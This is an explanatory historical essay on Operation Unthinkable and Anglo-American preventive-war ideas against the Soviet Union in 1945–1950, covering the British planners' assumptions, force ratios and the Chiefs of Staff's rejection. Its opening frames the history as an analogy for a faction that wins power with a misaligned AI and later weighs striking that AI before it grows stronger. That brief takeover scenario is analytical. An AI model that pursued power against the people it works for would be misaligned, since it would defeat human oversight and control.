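# Proposals for preventive war on the Soviet Union, 1945–1950, and the question of a powerful AI ally

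## What is a preventive war, and why was one proposed against an ally in 1945?

In the five years after Germany's defeat, some British and American leaders, officers and intellectuals considered or urged a war against the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, but neither government started one. The earliest plan was Operation Unthinkable, for which the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had his military planners study an attack on Soviet forces in Germany and Poland in May 1945. Later, some people in the United States wanted to use the atomic bomb, or threaten to use it, before the Soviet Union could build one.

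A faction (a state, company or group competing with other people for power) may one day face a similar choice after winning with the help of a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of the people it works for. If the faction distrusted the AI and expected it to grow stronger, would it turn against the AI before the AI could overpower it?

A *preventive war* is a war that a state starts because it expects a rival to be stronger later, although the rival is not about to attack. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the usual modern example, because the US government feared weapons that Iraq might one day have and did not expect an Iraqi attack that spring. A *pre-emptive strike* is an attack on an enemy that is believed to be about to attack. Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is the textbook case, since Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and Israeli leaders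 said they expected war within days, though historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked. People often confuse the two terms, and American officials described their Iraq policy as pre-emption.

If a state holds back from a pre-emptive strike and its fears are right, the enemy attacks almost at once. Holding back from a preventive war gives it some years of peace, during which the rival may weaken, change its aims or never attack. A state that chooses preventive war therefore accepts a certain war now to avoid a possible one later, and the case for doing so depends on a forecast of the rival's strength and intentions several years ahead.

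A side's *window of advantage* is the period in which it is stronger than it expects to be later. Because the comparison is with its own future position, a side can be inside its window and still be too weak to win. For Britain in 1945, the window came from the size of the Western armies in Europe. For the United States, it soon came from the *atomic monopoly*, the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. The monopoly began on 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested the first bomb in New Mexico, about two weeks after the British planners' provisional date for their attack. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Some of the proposals from those years were for *conditional preventive war*, meaning an ultimatum on a political demand, followed by war if Moscow refused.

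### Why winners fall out

Victory can give the victors a motive for preventive war against each other. While Germany was still fighting, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed each other's armies, and any open quarrel would have helped Hitler. Germany's surrender removed that restraint and left their armies near their greatest strength, facing each other across central Europe. The side that expected to send its soldiers home sooner could see that it might never again be so well placed to fight.

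Wars between former partners are fairly common. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, count twenty-six war-winning coalitions since 1815 and find that in twelve of them at least two members later fought each other. In 1913, for example, Bulgaria attacked Serbia over the division of Macedonia, months after the two had helped take it from the Ottoman Empire. The count includes wars fought for any motive, so it doesn't measure how often former partners fight preventive wars. But Phillips and Wolford also find that a shift of power inside the coalition makes war between its members more likely, because they can no longer rely on each other to respect the settlement (political scientists call this a commitment problem). Members are less likely to fight each other if the enemy they defeated remains strong.

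Germany's defeat in May 1945 removed the common enemy from Europe, the region Churchill was worried about. Japan was still fighting, and the American government, which was about to shift much of its effort to the Pacific, wanted Soviet help to defeat it. This partly explains why the idea of fighting the Soviet Union came up first in London.

### Suspicion before victory

Britain and the Soviet Union became allies out of need, and only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and shared in the partition of Poland. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year treaty of alliance in 1942, but by 1944, with Germany still undefeated, British officials were already discussing the Soviet Union as a possible enemy.

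They started from its strength. In April 1944 the Foreign Office's *Probable Post-War Tendencies in Soviet Foreign Policy as Affecting British Interests* (1944) forecast that within about ten years the Soviet Union would be "immensely strong" in manpower, economic resources and industry. Its aims, the officials thought, were far harder to predict. A committee of one diplomat and three officers then tried to work out what Soviet policy could mean for British defence. Their paper, the Post-Hostilities Planning Sub-Committee's *Effect of Soviet Policy on British Strategic Interests* (1944), bears the date 6 June, which happens to be the day of the Normandy landings. The committee named four vital interests that the Soviet Union might threaten:

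- oil from Iraq and Persia
- the Mediterranean route, by way of Turkey
- Britain's sea communications, if the Soviet Union became a first-class naval and air power
- Britain's industrial areas, if it built a large force of strategic bombers

Still, the committee found no evidence that Soviet leaders or their people wanted to dominate Europe. It first recommended bringing the Soviet Union into a system of world security. If that failed, it recommended that Britain strengthen the existing treaty. The paper's mildness was probably due in part to the committee's instructions to assume that Britain would keep seeking the friendliest possible relations with Moscow. The paper is good evidence that planners had begun to think about a Soviet threat, but not that they expected a war.

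By August the military's tone was harsher. Orme Sargent, a senior Foreign Office official, warned the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, in *Note from the Deputy Undersecretary for Foreign Affairs, O. G. Sargent* (1944) that the Chiefs of Staff and their planners were treating the Soviet Union as "enemy number one" and even thinking of German help against it. He had their minutes as proof. The Chiefs had written that Germany might be the key to Britain's security, and a draft by their planners favoured breaking Germany up partly because some of the pieces might then join a western bloc. Eden wrote "This is very bad" in the margin. When he raised the matter with General Ismay, Churchill's chief military assistant, Ismay replied that the Chiefs had not thought it over, and little came of the exchange.

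A month later a colleague of Sargent's argued against this kind of planning. Wilson (1944), in *Note from G. Wilson, Foreign Office Northern Department*, accepted that the Soviet Union was the only power in Europe that could endanger Britain, but thought that preparing against it would bring on the danger the military feared. He expected the Russians to find out and respond in kind, which they could do faster and more ruthlessly than Britain. Wilson wanted regular talks between the British and Soviet staffs instead.

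All of this happened before the Red Army took Warsaw and before Stalin made the promises at Yalta that he later broke. The military was suspicious mostly because the war was about to leave a single great land power in Europe. Soviet conduct in 1945 made this existing suspicion much worse.

### Poland and the line of contact

Britain had gone to war in 1939 over the German invasion of Poland, and by the end of the war some 250,000 Polish soldiers were serving on the Allied side. Churchill was willing to divide influence over other countries with Stalin. The historian Jonathan Walker, in *Operation Unthinkable*, a lecture at the National Archives in London, describes how Churchill pushed a note across a table to Stalin with percentages of influence, country by country, and Stalin ticked it. Churchill left Poland off the list because he wanted to keep it relatively free.

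By the time Churchill, Stalin and President Roosevelt met at Yalta in February 1945, Stalin had virtual control of Poland and was setting up a pro-Soviet provisional government there. The three leaders issued a declaration, printed in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference* (1945), that promised the liberated peoples of Europe freely elected governments. For Poland they agreed on "free and unfettered elections as soon as possible", with universal suffrage and a secret ballot. The three powers restated this pledge at Potsdam that summer, in a text published by the US State Department. The British and Americans could not enforce it in a country full of Soviet troops. In early May a new quarrel broke out over sixteen Polish negotiators whom the Red Army had arrested. *As the Nazi threat dies, the Red Army rises* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) reports that the Soviets accused them of causing the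 deaths of 200 Red Army officers.

The Western allies had only land to bargain with. American and Soviet troops had met at Torgau on the Elbe on 25 April. The Red Army held Berlin, Vienna, Budapest and Warsaw, but the Americans and British had advanced well past the agreed edge of the Soviet occupation zone and were now due to pull back. Churchill (1945), in *Telegram from the Prime Minister W. Churchill to the Foreign Secretary*, told Eden on 4 May that withdrawing would let Russian domination sweep forward 120 miles on a front of 300 or 400 miles. He wanted the armies to stay put until Stalin had satisfied the West about Poland and shown that the Soviet occupation of Germany would be temporary. Unless the powers settled these questions before the American armies left Europe, he saw very little prospect of preventing a third world war. He hoped for an "early and speedy showdown and settlement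 with Russia".

### The telegram of 12 May 1945

The American armies in Europe were about to shrink for two reasons. The war against Japan, which people then expected to last into 1946, required hundreds of thousands of their soldiers. Most of the rest wanted to go home, and the army had promised to let millions of them do so. According to an editors' note to Churchill's telegram to Eden, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, told the British on 16 May that 1.56 million of the 3.27 million American soldiers in Europe would remain by December.

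Churchill did not yet have that figure when he wrote to the new American president, Harry Truman, on 12 May, a month after Roosevelt's death. But he knew that half of the American air force in Europe had begun to move to the Pacific. His telegram, which the National Archives has published as *Churchill post Yalta* (1945), is the clearest statement of the fear of a closing window. He wrote that the British armies would shrink, the Canadians would certainly leave, and the French were weak. He asked "What will be the position in a year or two", when the West might have a handful of divisions and Russia might choose to keep two or three hundred. He warned that the Russians could then advance to the North Sea and the Atlantic. The telegram also uses the phrase "iron curtain", ten months before Churchill made it famous in a speech at Fulton, Missouri.

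His forecast about the Western side was right, and if anything too cautious. Japan surrendered in August, far sooner than expected, and soldiers bound for the Pacific could demand to go home too. The US Army discharged about 1.2 million people a month from September to December, but that was still too slow for thousands of soldiers, who protested in London, Paris, Germany and the Philippines, as the National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered* recounts. By July 1947 the army had shrunk from eight million soldiers to 684,000, and from 89 divisions to 12.

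The army's ability to fight fell faster than those numbers suggest. It discharged soldiers individually rather than by unit, in order of points earned for months of service, campaigns, medals, wounds and children, so the most experienced left first. In January 1946 Marshall's successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, told Congress that most of the sergeants and specialists had gone and that "units that we call units, are really not units". *America's First Cold War Army 1945–1950* (Epley, 1999) quotes this testimony and describes the effect on combat readiness as disastrous.

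Churchill read the telegram aloud in November 1946, at a private meeting with Clement Attlee, who had replaced him as prime minister. According to the minutes, *From the record of the meeting in the Parliamentary Office* (1946), he said that everything he foresaw had happened, and that he didn't blame the government, since his own party would have sent the soldiers home just as fast. "Democracies must demobilise – despotisms had no need to do so," he said. If that is true, a democracy that wins a war alongside a dictatorship starts to lose its advantage over that ally on the day of victory, whatever its leaders want.

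The Soviet half of the forecast was less accurate. Two weeks before the meeting, Churchill had asked in Parliament whether more than 200 Soviet divisions stood on a war footing in the occupied countries. Attlee now gave him the official British estimate of 1.5 million soldiers, or roughly 99 divisions, and said the government believed the Russians had no intention of going to war at present. This was still far more than the West had on the continent, but despotism may not have been the main reason the force was so large. The editors of the minutes point out that Soviet industry and agriculture lay in ruins and could not easily absorb millions of returning soldiers. The Soviet army never advanced to the Atlantic. Churchill had judged its capability fairly well, but the case for a preventive war also depended on his being right about Stalin's intentions.

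In the telegram, Churchill asked Truman for a personal meeting with Stalin to reach an understanding "before we weaken our Armies mortally or retire to the zones of occupation"; he did not propose a war. The next day, in a message preserved in the *Leahy Papers* (1945), he pressed for a conference in June. Expecting to grow weaker is as much a reason to negotiate early as to fight early, because a demand carries more weight while the army behind it still exists. But negotiating left open what to do if Stalin refused. That same month Churchill put a version of this question to his Chiefs of Staff, and for the time being he did not tell the Americans.

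## What did Operation Unthinkable propose?

Churchill's question went to the Joint Planning Staff, three officers, one from each service, who drew up war plans for the Chiefs of Staff. Their report, *Operation Unthinkable* (1945), is dated 22 May, two weeks after Germany's surrender. In it they examined a surprise attack on the Red Army in Germany and Poland by British, American and Polish troops, which German troops would join later. To keep the work secret, they did not consult the usual staff in the service ministries. According to Walker, they also did not consult the Americans, who would have had to provide much of the army, and nobody told the Poles.

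The date of Churchill's instruction to the planners is unknown. The Russian historian Oleg Rzheshevsky puts it no later than 1 April, when Germany was still fighting. Samokhin, in *К вопросу о времени разработки плана «Немыслимое»* ("On the Dating of the 'Unthinkable' Plan"), argues that it came no earlier than 20 April, because the speed of the Soviet advance on Berlin took Churchill by surprise. Walker prefers early May. If Rzheshevsky is right, Churchill was preparing for war with an ally he still needed. The later dates, however, fit better with the alarm in his telegrams of 4 and 12 May.

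Churchill had asked for a study. Isakova (2005), reviewing Julian Lewis's book *Changing Direction*, quotes Churchill's request to examine "from military point of view the possibility of driving" the Soviet Union back. The planners were told to assume that the attack would begin on 1 July 1945, though popular accounts often treat this as the day fixed for it. They needed a date because the Western armies were about to shrink, so the number of divisions available depended on when the attack began. No order to attack followed. In late June and early July, as Samokhin notes, the Western armies pulled back from the Soviet zone and Soviet troops moved in.

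### The planners' instructions

The instructions contained six assumptions:

- The public in the British Empire and the United States fully supports the war, so the troops' morale stays high.
- Polish forces give full assistance, and the Allies can use German manpower and what is left of German industry.
- Other Western countries provide bases if the Allies need them, but no troops.
- The Soviet Union allies itself with Japan.
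- The war begins on 1 July 1945.
- The Allies go on releasing soldiers and moving them to other theatres until 1 July, and then stop.

The first was the least plausible. The British government had spent years praising the Red Army. In *Operation Unthinkable – Inside Churchill's Abortive Plan* (2021), the historian Giles Milton quotes General Ismay's reminder that the public had heard that the Russians "had done the lion's share of the fighting". Soldiers who had just fought their way across Europe expected to go home, and Walker can't believe that their morale would have survived news of another campaign. He sees a hint of preparation in how slowly Britain released its soldiers, at about 3,000 a day in May and June. But Britain's main release scheme began only on 18 June, which explains the slow pace at least as well.

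The second assumption relied on both Polish and German soldiers, who might have refused to serve together. The Poles had the strongest reason to fight for Poland, but they had been at war with Germany since 1939. *Operation Unthinkable – Churchill's Plans to Invade the Soviet Union*, on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, finds it inconceivable that they would have accepted German soldiers back in their country. The last assumption required the American government to stop moving troops to the Pacific while Japan was still undefeated, for a war that nobody had yet mentioned to it.

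Two of the plan's assumptions made the task harder. It counted no French or other Western troops, which was cautious. It also assumed that the Soviet Union would ally with Japan. That was pessimistic, since Stalin had promised at Yalta to fight Japan and did so in August. But a British and American attack would have given the Soviet Union and Japan the same enemies, so it was sensible to plan for an alliance.

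On balance, the instructions told the planners to assume far more political support than any British government could have relied on. This makes their pessimism more convincing, because they reached it even while assuming that the hardest political problems were solved.

### Total war or a quick success

The political object was "to impose upon Russia the will of the United States and British Empire". The planners said this might mean "no more than a square deal for Poland", a phrase they did not define. But a modest demand would not necessarily keep the war small, because the Soviets would choose how hard to resist and, the planners wrote, were "in a position to have" total war if they wanted it.

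The Allies would attack without warning and only then see whether Stalin accepted their terms, so the plan was not a conditional preventive war. By issuing an ultimatum first, they would have given up surprise, one of the few advantages they had.

The planners then considered two hypotheses. The first was that only victory in a total war would achieve the objective. They did not think they were competent to judge the chance of a revolution in the Soviet Union, so they examined two ways to defeat the country militarily.

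One way to defeat the Soviet Union was to occupy so much of the country that it could no longer make war. Germany had tried this and reached the Moscow area, the Volga and the Caucasus, but the Soviet Union had moved its factories, developed new resources and fought on with Allied aid. The planners saw "virtually no limit" to how far the Allies might have to advance. Allied aid would now stop, a difference from 1941 that the planners did not pursue. Walker says the Soviet air force imported half of its high-grade aviation fuel and depended on Western aluminium to replace lost aircraft. A long war would therefore have strained the Soviet Union in ways the German invasion had not, but the Allies would first have had to survive the opening months.

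The other way was to destroy the Soviet armies in the field. The planners thought the Allies had better organisation, slightly better equipment and higher morale, and considered only about a third of the Soviet divisions to be of a high standard. But the Red Army had competent commanders, had beaten the Germans, and outnumbered the Allies in Central Europe by about three to one. To overcome that, the United States would have to send a large part of its resources to Europe, and the Allies would have to re-equip and reorganise German and Western European manpower. The planners declined to forecast who would win a total war and were certain only that winning it would take a very long time.

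The second hypothesis was a *quick success*, a limited victory after which Moscow would accept terms without total war. The planners left it to the politicians to judge whether Stalin would give in. If the politicians were wrong, the Allies might be committed to the total war they had hoped to avoid. The Allies could not confine the fighting to Poland, since the Soviet Union could hit back elsewhere, so they would have to prepare for a world-wide struggle from the start. Even if Stalin gave in, he would still have a powerful army and could reopen the war whenever he liked.

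That last warning especially weakens the case for preventive war. A quick success would have moved the front line east without stopping the decline in Western strength that Churchill feared. American troops would still have wanted to go home, and Stalin could have waited for them to leave before taking Poland back. To keep Poland free, the Allies would have had to station a large army there for years or break Soviet power in a total war.

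### Two lines of advance

The planners put the main effort on land, in northern Europe. Their reasoning appears in an abridged Russian translation, *Работа с историческими источниками* ("Working with Historical Sources"). They expected the Allies to be superior at sea and in the air, but thought Soviet industry was too scattered to be a good target for bombers. The long Soviet supply lines were more vulnerable, especially at river crossings, but heavy bombers would be at a disadvantage in attacking them at first because they would have to fly from England.

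The British government has never released the planners' maps, so Walker drew his own from the movements described in the text. He shows two lines of advance:

- In the north, the Allies would move from Stettin (now Szczecin) towards Bydgoszcz, with part of the force turning to the Baltic coast and Gdańsk.
- In the south, they would move through Cottbus towards Poznań, with part of the force turning off to take Breslau (now Wrocław).

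If both advances succeeded, the Allies would hold a line from Gdańsk to Wrocław and wait for Stalin to return to negotiations. The southern advance was more dangerous because large Soviet forces stood in Czechoslovakia, on its right flank. The deeper the Allies went into Poland, the more easily those forces could cut them off.

According to Milton, the plan was for the Allies to first push the Red Army back to the Oder and Neisse rivers, some 55 miles east of Berlin. A battle involving more than 8,000 tanks would follow around Schneidemühl (now Piła), compared with about 6,000 at Kursk in 1943. Brigadier Geoffrey Thompson, who represented the army on the planning team, wrote that the Allies would be "staking everything upon one great battle".

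If the Allies won and Stalin still refused to negotiate, they could stop on a long line and wait for a counter-attack, or keep advancing. Walker points out that mechanised troops would have struggled in the swamps and forests beyond Warsaw. The planners also expected a protracted total war if the Allies had not gained their quick success by winter.

The Allies could not be sure of surprise either. On 21 May, the day before the date on the Unthinkable report, Soviet staff officers in northern Germany told Moscow of rumours of a coming clash with Britain. Samokhin, who found their messages in the Russian military archives, writes that a British officer at Neustadt had talked that day of a war in which German units would take part. Four days later the same headquarters reported that the Allies had hidden equipment near Schwerin and were digging trenches at night. Samokhin found no document showing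 that Stalin knew of Unthinkable. But the messages suggest that the Red Army was already watching for signs of an attack, and a force large enough for the planned offensive would have been hard to hide.

### German troops

The planners hoped to add ten German divisions to the Allied army. Walker says that some 700,000 German soldiers remained in their military units, disarmed, until the end of 1945, which made the idea more plausible. On 14 May Churchill also ordered Field Marshal Montgomery, the British commander in Germany, not to destroy captured German weapons, in case they were needed for a war with the Soviet Union. Sources disagree about whether the planners meant to use the SS. Milton writes that Thompson proposed rearming both the regular army and the SS, while Walker says the plan left out SS formations.

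In either case the Germans would have come too late for the opening battle. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Allies would have had to re-equip them, which would have delayed their availability until the autumn. Gathering them earlier would have alerted Soviet agents to the attack. The same account cites a report to Montgomery that younger German officers were talking openly of the next war, but it also describes a shattered army, with over 1.25 million dead from the last weeks of fighting alone. Walker doubts that a German infantryman who had survived the eastern front would have wanted to go back.

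Waiting until the autumn also made the political problem worse. British cinemas began showing film of the concentration camps in April, and opinion hardened against the German military over the following months. By autumn, the Allies would have been preparing to try German leaders for waging aggressive war while using German soldiers in an aggressive war against the Soviet Union.

### Where the Soviet Union could strike back

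The planners expected the Soviet Union to respond far beyond Poland. It could occupy Norway (as far south as Trondheim, in Walker's account) and Greece, though they did not think either occupation would change the overall military position much. It could also take Turkey and close the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, which would keep the Allied navies out. South-eastern Europe would then be closed to British trade and influence.

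The greatest danger outside Europe was in Persia and Iraq. The planners thought the Soviet Union could send about eleven divisions there against three Indian brigade groups, roughly the size of one division. They did not see how the Allies could hold the oilfields. British officials had put this oil first on their list of vital interests in 1944, so Britain could have lost something it valued more than Poland by attacking to help Poland.

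A Soviet alliance with Japan would free Japanese troops for a new offensive in China. The planners doubted that Japan could regain much of its lost territory, but the Allies would probably have to postpone their decisive operations, and the war with Japan might end in stalemate. The planners also doubted that the Soviet Union would attack India and thought it unlikely to attack the Allies in the Far East.

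The planners also worried about the territory behind their own front. Communists were strong in the French, Italian and Dutch resistance, and they expected Stalin to order these communists to sabotage Allied operations. In Germany the fighting had wrecked the railways, and millions of refugees were on the move. The Allies would have to use troops to repair and guard their supply routes, which would leave fewer for the attack.

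### The balance of forces

Accounts of Unthinkable give the Soviet advantage as 2.5, 3 or 4 to 1, and the Western army as 47 or 103 divisions. All these figures come from British estimates from May and June 1945, but they differ because they cover different areas, dates and types of unit.

| What the British counted | West | Soviet Union | Soviet advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces in Central Europe, May 1945 | not stated | not stated | about 3 to 1 |
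| **Attack into Poland, 1 July:** all divisions | 47 | 170 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Armoured divisions | 14 | 30 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Infantry divisions | 33 | 140 | 4.2 to 1 |
| **Europe and the Middle East, 1 July:** all divisions | 103 | 264 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Armoured divisions | 23 | 36 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Infantry divisions | 80 | 228 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Tactical aircraft, 1 July | 6,048 | 11,802 | 2 to 1 |
| Strategic (long-range) aircraft, 1 July | 2,750 | 960 | West ahead, 2.9 to 1 |

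The often-quoted 4 to 1 is the ratio for infantry in the attack on Poland, and 2.5 to 1 is the rounded ratio for all divisions across the wider region. The 3 to 1 ratio is for Central Europe in May, before more Western troops had left. The smaller size of Soviet divisions does not explain away the gap, because the planners had already allowed for it. The 170 Soviet divisions are counted as divisions of Allied size, according to Gateway to Russia's *How the West planned to crush the USSR immediately after WWII*.

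Most important for the plan, the Allies could use only 47 of their 103 divisions in the attack, while the Soviet Union could meet it with almost two-thirds of its own. The other 56 Allied divisions were elsewhere or had other work, including guarding supply routes through Germany. An attacker with the smaller army usually tries to gather superior numbers at one point, but the Allies would have been more heavily outnumbered at the point of attack than in the region as a whole. Even with all ten German divisions in place on the first day, they would have been outnumbered three to one.

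The Soviet Union had twice as many tactical aircraft, the kind that support armies in battle, but many were obsolete or damaged, and the planners still expected the Allies to have the upper hand in the air. Walker gives a figure of 3,000 Soviet bombers, compared with 960 in the table, probably because he includes short-range bombers. None of the estimates includes atomic bombs.

The planners thought the Red Army was tough as well as large. They called it "exceedingly tough" and wrote that it could live and move on fewer supplies than any Western army, as quoted in War and Peace's *World War II* (2015). They warned in their conclusions that a government starting this war "must be prepared to be committed to a total war", which would be long and costly. Even if politicians decided that a quick success would be enough, the planners thought it extremely doubtful that one could be achieved. The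 Chiefs of Staff agreed on 8 June, and Churchill then asked how Britain could defend itself if the Red Army advanced west. The study of that question is now in the same file as the original plan, which The National Archives' *Contingency planning against possible Russian aggression* lists under a title that describes only the defensive study.

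## Why did the British Chiefs of Staff reject it?

The Chiefs of Staff, who headed Britain's army, navy and air force, took seventeen days to turn the attack down. Field Marshal Sir Alan Brooke, the head of the army, read the planners' report on the evening of 24 May 1945 and wrote in his diary that the idea was "fantastic and the chance of success quite impossible". His entry for 31 May says that the Chiefs met and became more convinced than ever that the idea was "unthinkable". *Churchill's "Unthinkable" War* (Lewis, 1998), a letter to the *Daily Telegraph*, quotes both entries.

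Brooke also wrote that Russia was from now on "all-powerful in Europe". Churchill had warned Truman that the Russians might be able to march to the Atlantic in a year or two, but Brooke thought the balance of power had already shifted to them. Churchill was right that Britain's position would get worse, but it was already too weak for a war in July.

### A long war that depended on the Americans

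The Chiefs sent Churchill their formal answer on 8 June. They wrote that Britain did not have the strength to win "a quick but limited success" and that, once fighting started, it would face "a protracted war against heavy odds". The historian David Freeman quotes this passage in a review of Walker's book. The Chiefs ruled out the quick success that the planners had only doubted, so Stalin's likely response to it no longer mattered.

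The planners had to assume that the American public would support the war, but the Chiefs of Staff doubted this too. They wrote that the odds would become "fanciful" if the Americans "grew weary and indifferent" and the Pacific war began to draw them away.

Accounts disagree about which document contains the word "fanciful". Milton quotes it from the Chiefs' rejection of the attack, while others place it in the study of Britain's defences that followed in July. Milton is probably right, because the sentence begins "These odds, moreover", which follows directly from the "heavy odds" in the passage that Freeman quotes. But Milton then presents "quite impossible" as the conclusion of the same document, when it comes from Brooke's private diary two weeks earlier.

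The Chiefs had seen figures that justified their worry about the Americans. According to the editors' note to Churchill's telegram to Eden, they had received General Marshall's forecast of American withdrawals in a telegram from Washington. The planners feared a long war, which would have set in that winter. By then most of the American army was due to have left, unless Truman changed his plans for defeating Japan.

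Britain could perhaps have started the war, but it could not have kept the United States in it. Even if Truman had agreed in June to join, he could have lost public support for the war by Christmas, leaving Britain to face the Red Army almost alone.

About ten years later, in *Notes on My Life*, Brooke gave another reason, which Lewis also quotes. Brooke recalled that the best the Chiefs could hope for was to drive the Russians back to about the line the Germans had reached. "And then what?" he asked, wondering whether the Allies would have to "remain mobilised indefinitely" to hold them there.

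The recollection is more optimistic than the diary, since the German line ran deep inside the Soviet Union and in May 1945 Brooke had seen no chance of success. Hindsight may also have made the question more pointed, but the planners had already given much the same warning in May.

Brooke's question exposes a flaw in the reasoning for an attack. Churchill wanted to act early because the Western armies were about to go home. But the Allies could have held what they won only if voters let those armies stay in Europe for years. If voters would allow that, the West could protect itself without attacking and had much less reason to hurry.

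### Was the objection military, political or moral?

The objections that historians quote from the Chiefs' answer concern military strength and American resolve. General Ismay objected on more political grounds. According to Milton, he told Brigadier Thompson that an alliance with what was left of Hitler's armies was "absolutely impossible for the leaders of democratic countries even to contemplate". He also thought that attacking the Russians so soon after praising them would be "catastrophic" for public morale. He was mainly judging what voters and soldiers would tolerate, though he may have shared their likely disgust.

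None of these officers is on record as objecting that it would be wrong to attack an ally, but this is weak evidence about what they believed. Churchill had asked them for a military study, so a moral argument would have fallen outside their instructions. A count of divisions was also harder for him to dispute than a moral objection. He felt strongly about Poland and could have replied with a moral argument of his own, like General George Patton's claim that the Allies had a duty to the countries Stalin was taking over.

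So the Chiefs may have thought the attack wrong without saying so. The documents show that they found the military objections sufficient reason to reject it, but not whether they would have rejected a war they expected to win.

The Chiefs rejected the plan to use German help against the Soviet Union once they had an estimate of what the war would involve, not out of trust in Stalin. They had been thinking of such help in 1944, less than a year earlier, and their opinion of the Soviet Union had not improved since.

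### The second study

Churchill replied on 10 June by asking for the defensive study, and did not argue for the attack. He kept the code name Unthinkable so that the staffs would realise this was still a precautionary study of "what, I hope, is still a purely hypothetical contingency".

The same three planners finished the new study on 11 July. Weapons and Warfare, which describes it in detail, notes that they assumed the Red Army had already overrun Western Europe, without discussing how or how quickly. They then examined four ways in which the Soviet Union might attack Britain from the far side of the Channel:

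- **Cutting the sea routes.** The Soviet Union could not threaten Allied shipping on anything like the scale of the German submarine campaign, and would need years to catch up.
- **Invasion.** Soviet forces had little experience of landing from the sea and hardly any merchant ships to supply a landing.
- **Air attack.** From French, Belgian and Dutch airfields, Soviet bombers could easily reach British factories and bases. The Royal Air Force would inflict very heavy losses but could not be certain of winning.
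- **Rockets and pilotless aircraft.** The planners expected the Soviet Union to mass-produce these soon and to launch far more than Germany had. They saw no effective way to reduce such a bombardment.

Churchill wanted to know whether the Allies could hold parts of the European coast. The planners advised against it. To keep the rockets out of range, the Allies would have to defend a continuous front well inside France and the Low Countries, which they could not do. Smaller footholds would show the enemy where the Allies were likely to begin a later return, and most of the aircraft based there would be busy protecting the soldiers around them.

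Britain would instead rely on its navy, some twenty British and American divisions in the south of the country, and an Anglo-American air force of 530 fighter and bomber squadrons. Defending Britain would therefore also require American help, though far less than a campaign in Poland would.

The planners thought that even if a Soviet army reached the Atlantic coast, as Churchill feared, the Soviets would need "some years" to prepare an invasion of Britain or a serious attack on its shipping. This weakened the argument for attacking first, because Britain could lose its advantage on the continent and still have time to rearm behind the Channel. The delay would not have protected France or the Netherlands, but it meant that Britain did not have to fight in 1945 to survive.

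Even the rocket threat was less urgent than the planners believed. The Soviet Union had plans for the German V-2 and was about to take over the factory that built it, but it had no complete rockets and too few German specialists. Weapons and Warfare estimates that it needed at least another year to make enough V-2s to endanger the West.

Fear of a Soviet nuclear attack cannot have been a reason for the rejection, though some popular accounts, including Amy Irvine's article for History Hit (2023), list it as one. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until August 1949. Even the United States had not yet tested one when the Chiefs gave their answer, which is why, as Freeman points out, the planners described a conventional war. Their real fear of Soviet rockets may have caused the confusion. Irvine also writes that the United States opposed the plan once it learned of it, but according to Freeman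 nobody showed it to the Americans.

### What Moscow knew

On 18 May, four days before the planners reported, Churchill lost his temper with the Soviet ambassador, Fyodor Gusev, at breakfast. In *Extract from the telegram of the Soviet Ambassador in the UK*, Gusev (1945) told Moscow that Churchill spoke about Poland and Trieste with "great irritation and undisguised malice". Gusev also reported "a lot of blackmail and threats, and not just blackmail". Yugoslav communists were trying to take Trieste, an Adriatic port, and British planners worried that a clash there could start a world war.

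Soviet agents could also see that the British were keeping captured German weapons, as Churchill had ordered on 14 May. Walker describes huge compounds where British soldiers guarded German artillery and even aircraft, and he thinks Stalin obviously knew about them.

Soviet staff officers in northern Germany sent other warnings besides their reports of rumours and hidden equipment on 21 and 25 May. Samokhin found a report of 26 May about camouflaged tanks near Hamburg and concealed airfields. The staff had also noticed German officers near Neustadt who were still armed and free, and British engineers restoring a shell factory in Lübeck. The 26 May report attributed the talk of war to Germans, who gave Poland as the main cause. Such talk could have started without a leak from London. Milton quotes a Berliner who heard in the shelters at the end of April that the Western allies had quarrelled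 with the Russians and might join the Germans.

These documents are good evidence that Moscow suspected British intentions, but none of them mentions the plan itself. The claim that Stalin had learned of it therefore rests on inference, much of it about Soviet troop movements.

The historian John Erickson argued that a leak would explain why Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet commander in Germany, suddenly regrouped his forces in June 1945, strengthened his defences and studied the Western positions. Samokhin calls this conjecture. On 10 June the Soviet high command began turning its wartime army groups into occupation forces and its tank corps into smaller divisions, and in late June Soviet troops began to move into the areas the Western armies were leaving. These changes would have required a great deal of movement even if Stalin had never heard of Unthinkable.

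The dates count heavily against a bolder claim by the Russian writer Valentin Falin, that the Soviet assault on Berlin was a response to Churchill's plan. The Soviet high command had worked out the main idea of the Berlin operation in November 1944, and it signed the first order for the final assault on the night before 2 April 1945. Samokhin thinks Churchill did not ask for the study until at least 20 April.

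Other writers suggest that a spy passed on the plan. Walker suggests Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who gave the Soviets telegrams between Churchill and Truman. Maclean was certainly willing, but he was unlikely to find the plan in Washington because the British were hiding it from the Americans. Andrew Lownie, in a biography of Guy Burgess, another British official who spied for Moscow, writes that Burgess passed on details.

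Samokhin does not rule out that Stalin knew of the plan. But Stalin did not need it to conclude that Churchill was hostile, since Churchill had made that plain to the ambassador and was storing German guns. The Chiefs rejected the attack in secret, but the preparations in Germany had already given Moscow grounds for suspicion, much as Wilson at the Foreign Office had feared in 1944.

### What Churchill wanted

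Historians disagree about whether Churchill wanted this war or only wanted to know whether he could fight it. Milton thinks he was serious. Churchill had wanted to crush the Soviet regime since the Russian Revolution, and in 1919 he sent British troops to help its opponents in the civil war. Milton argues that the alliance against Hitler only interrupted this hostility, and that in 1945 Churchill went back to treating the Soviet Union as the main enemy.

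Milton adds that Churchill regretted the Chiefs' decision, and cites Churchill's warning to Eden about a third world war as evidence. But Churchill sent that warning on 4 May, five weeks before the Chiefs gave their answer, so he could not have been reacting to their decision.

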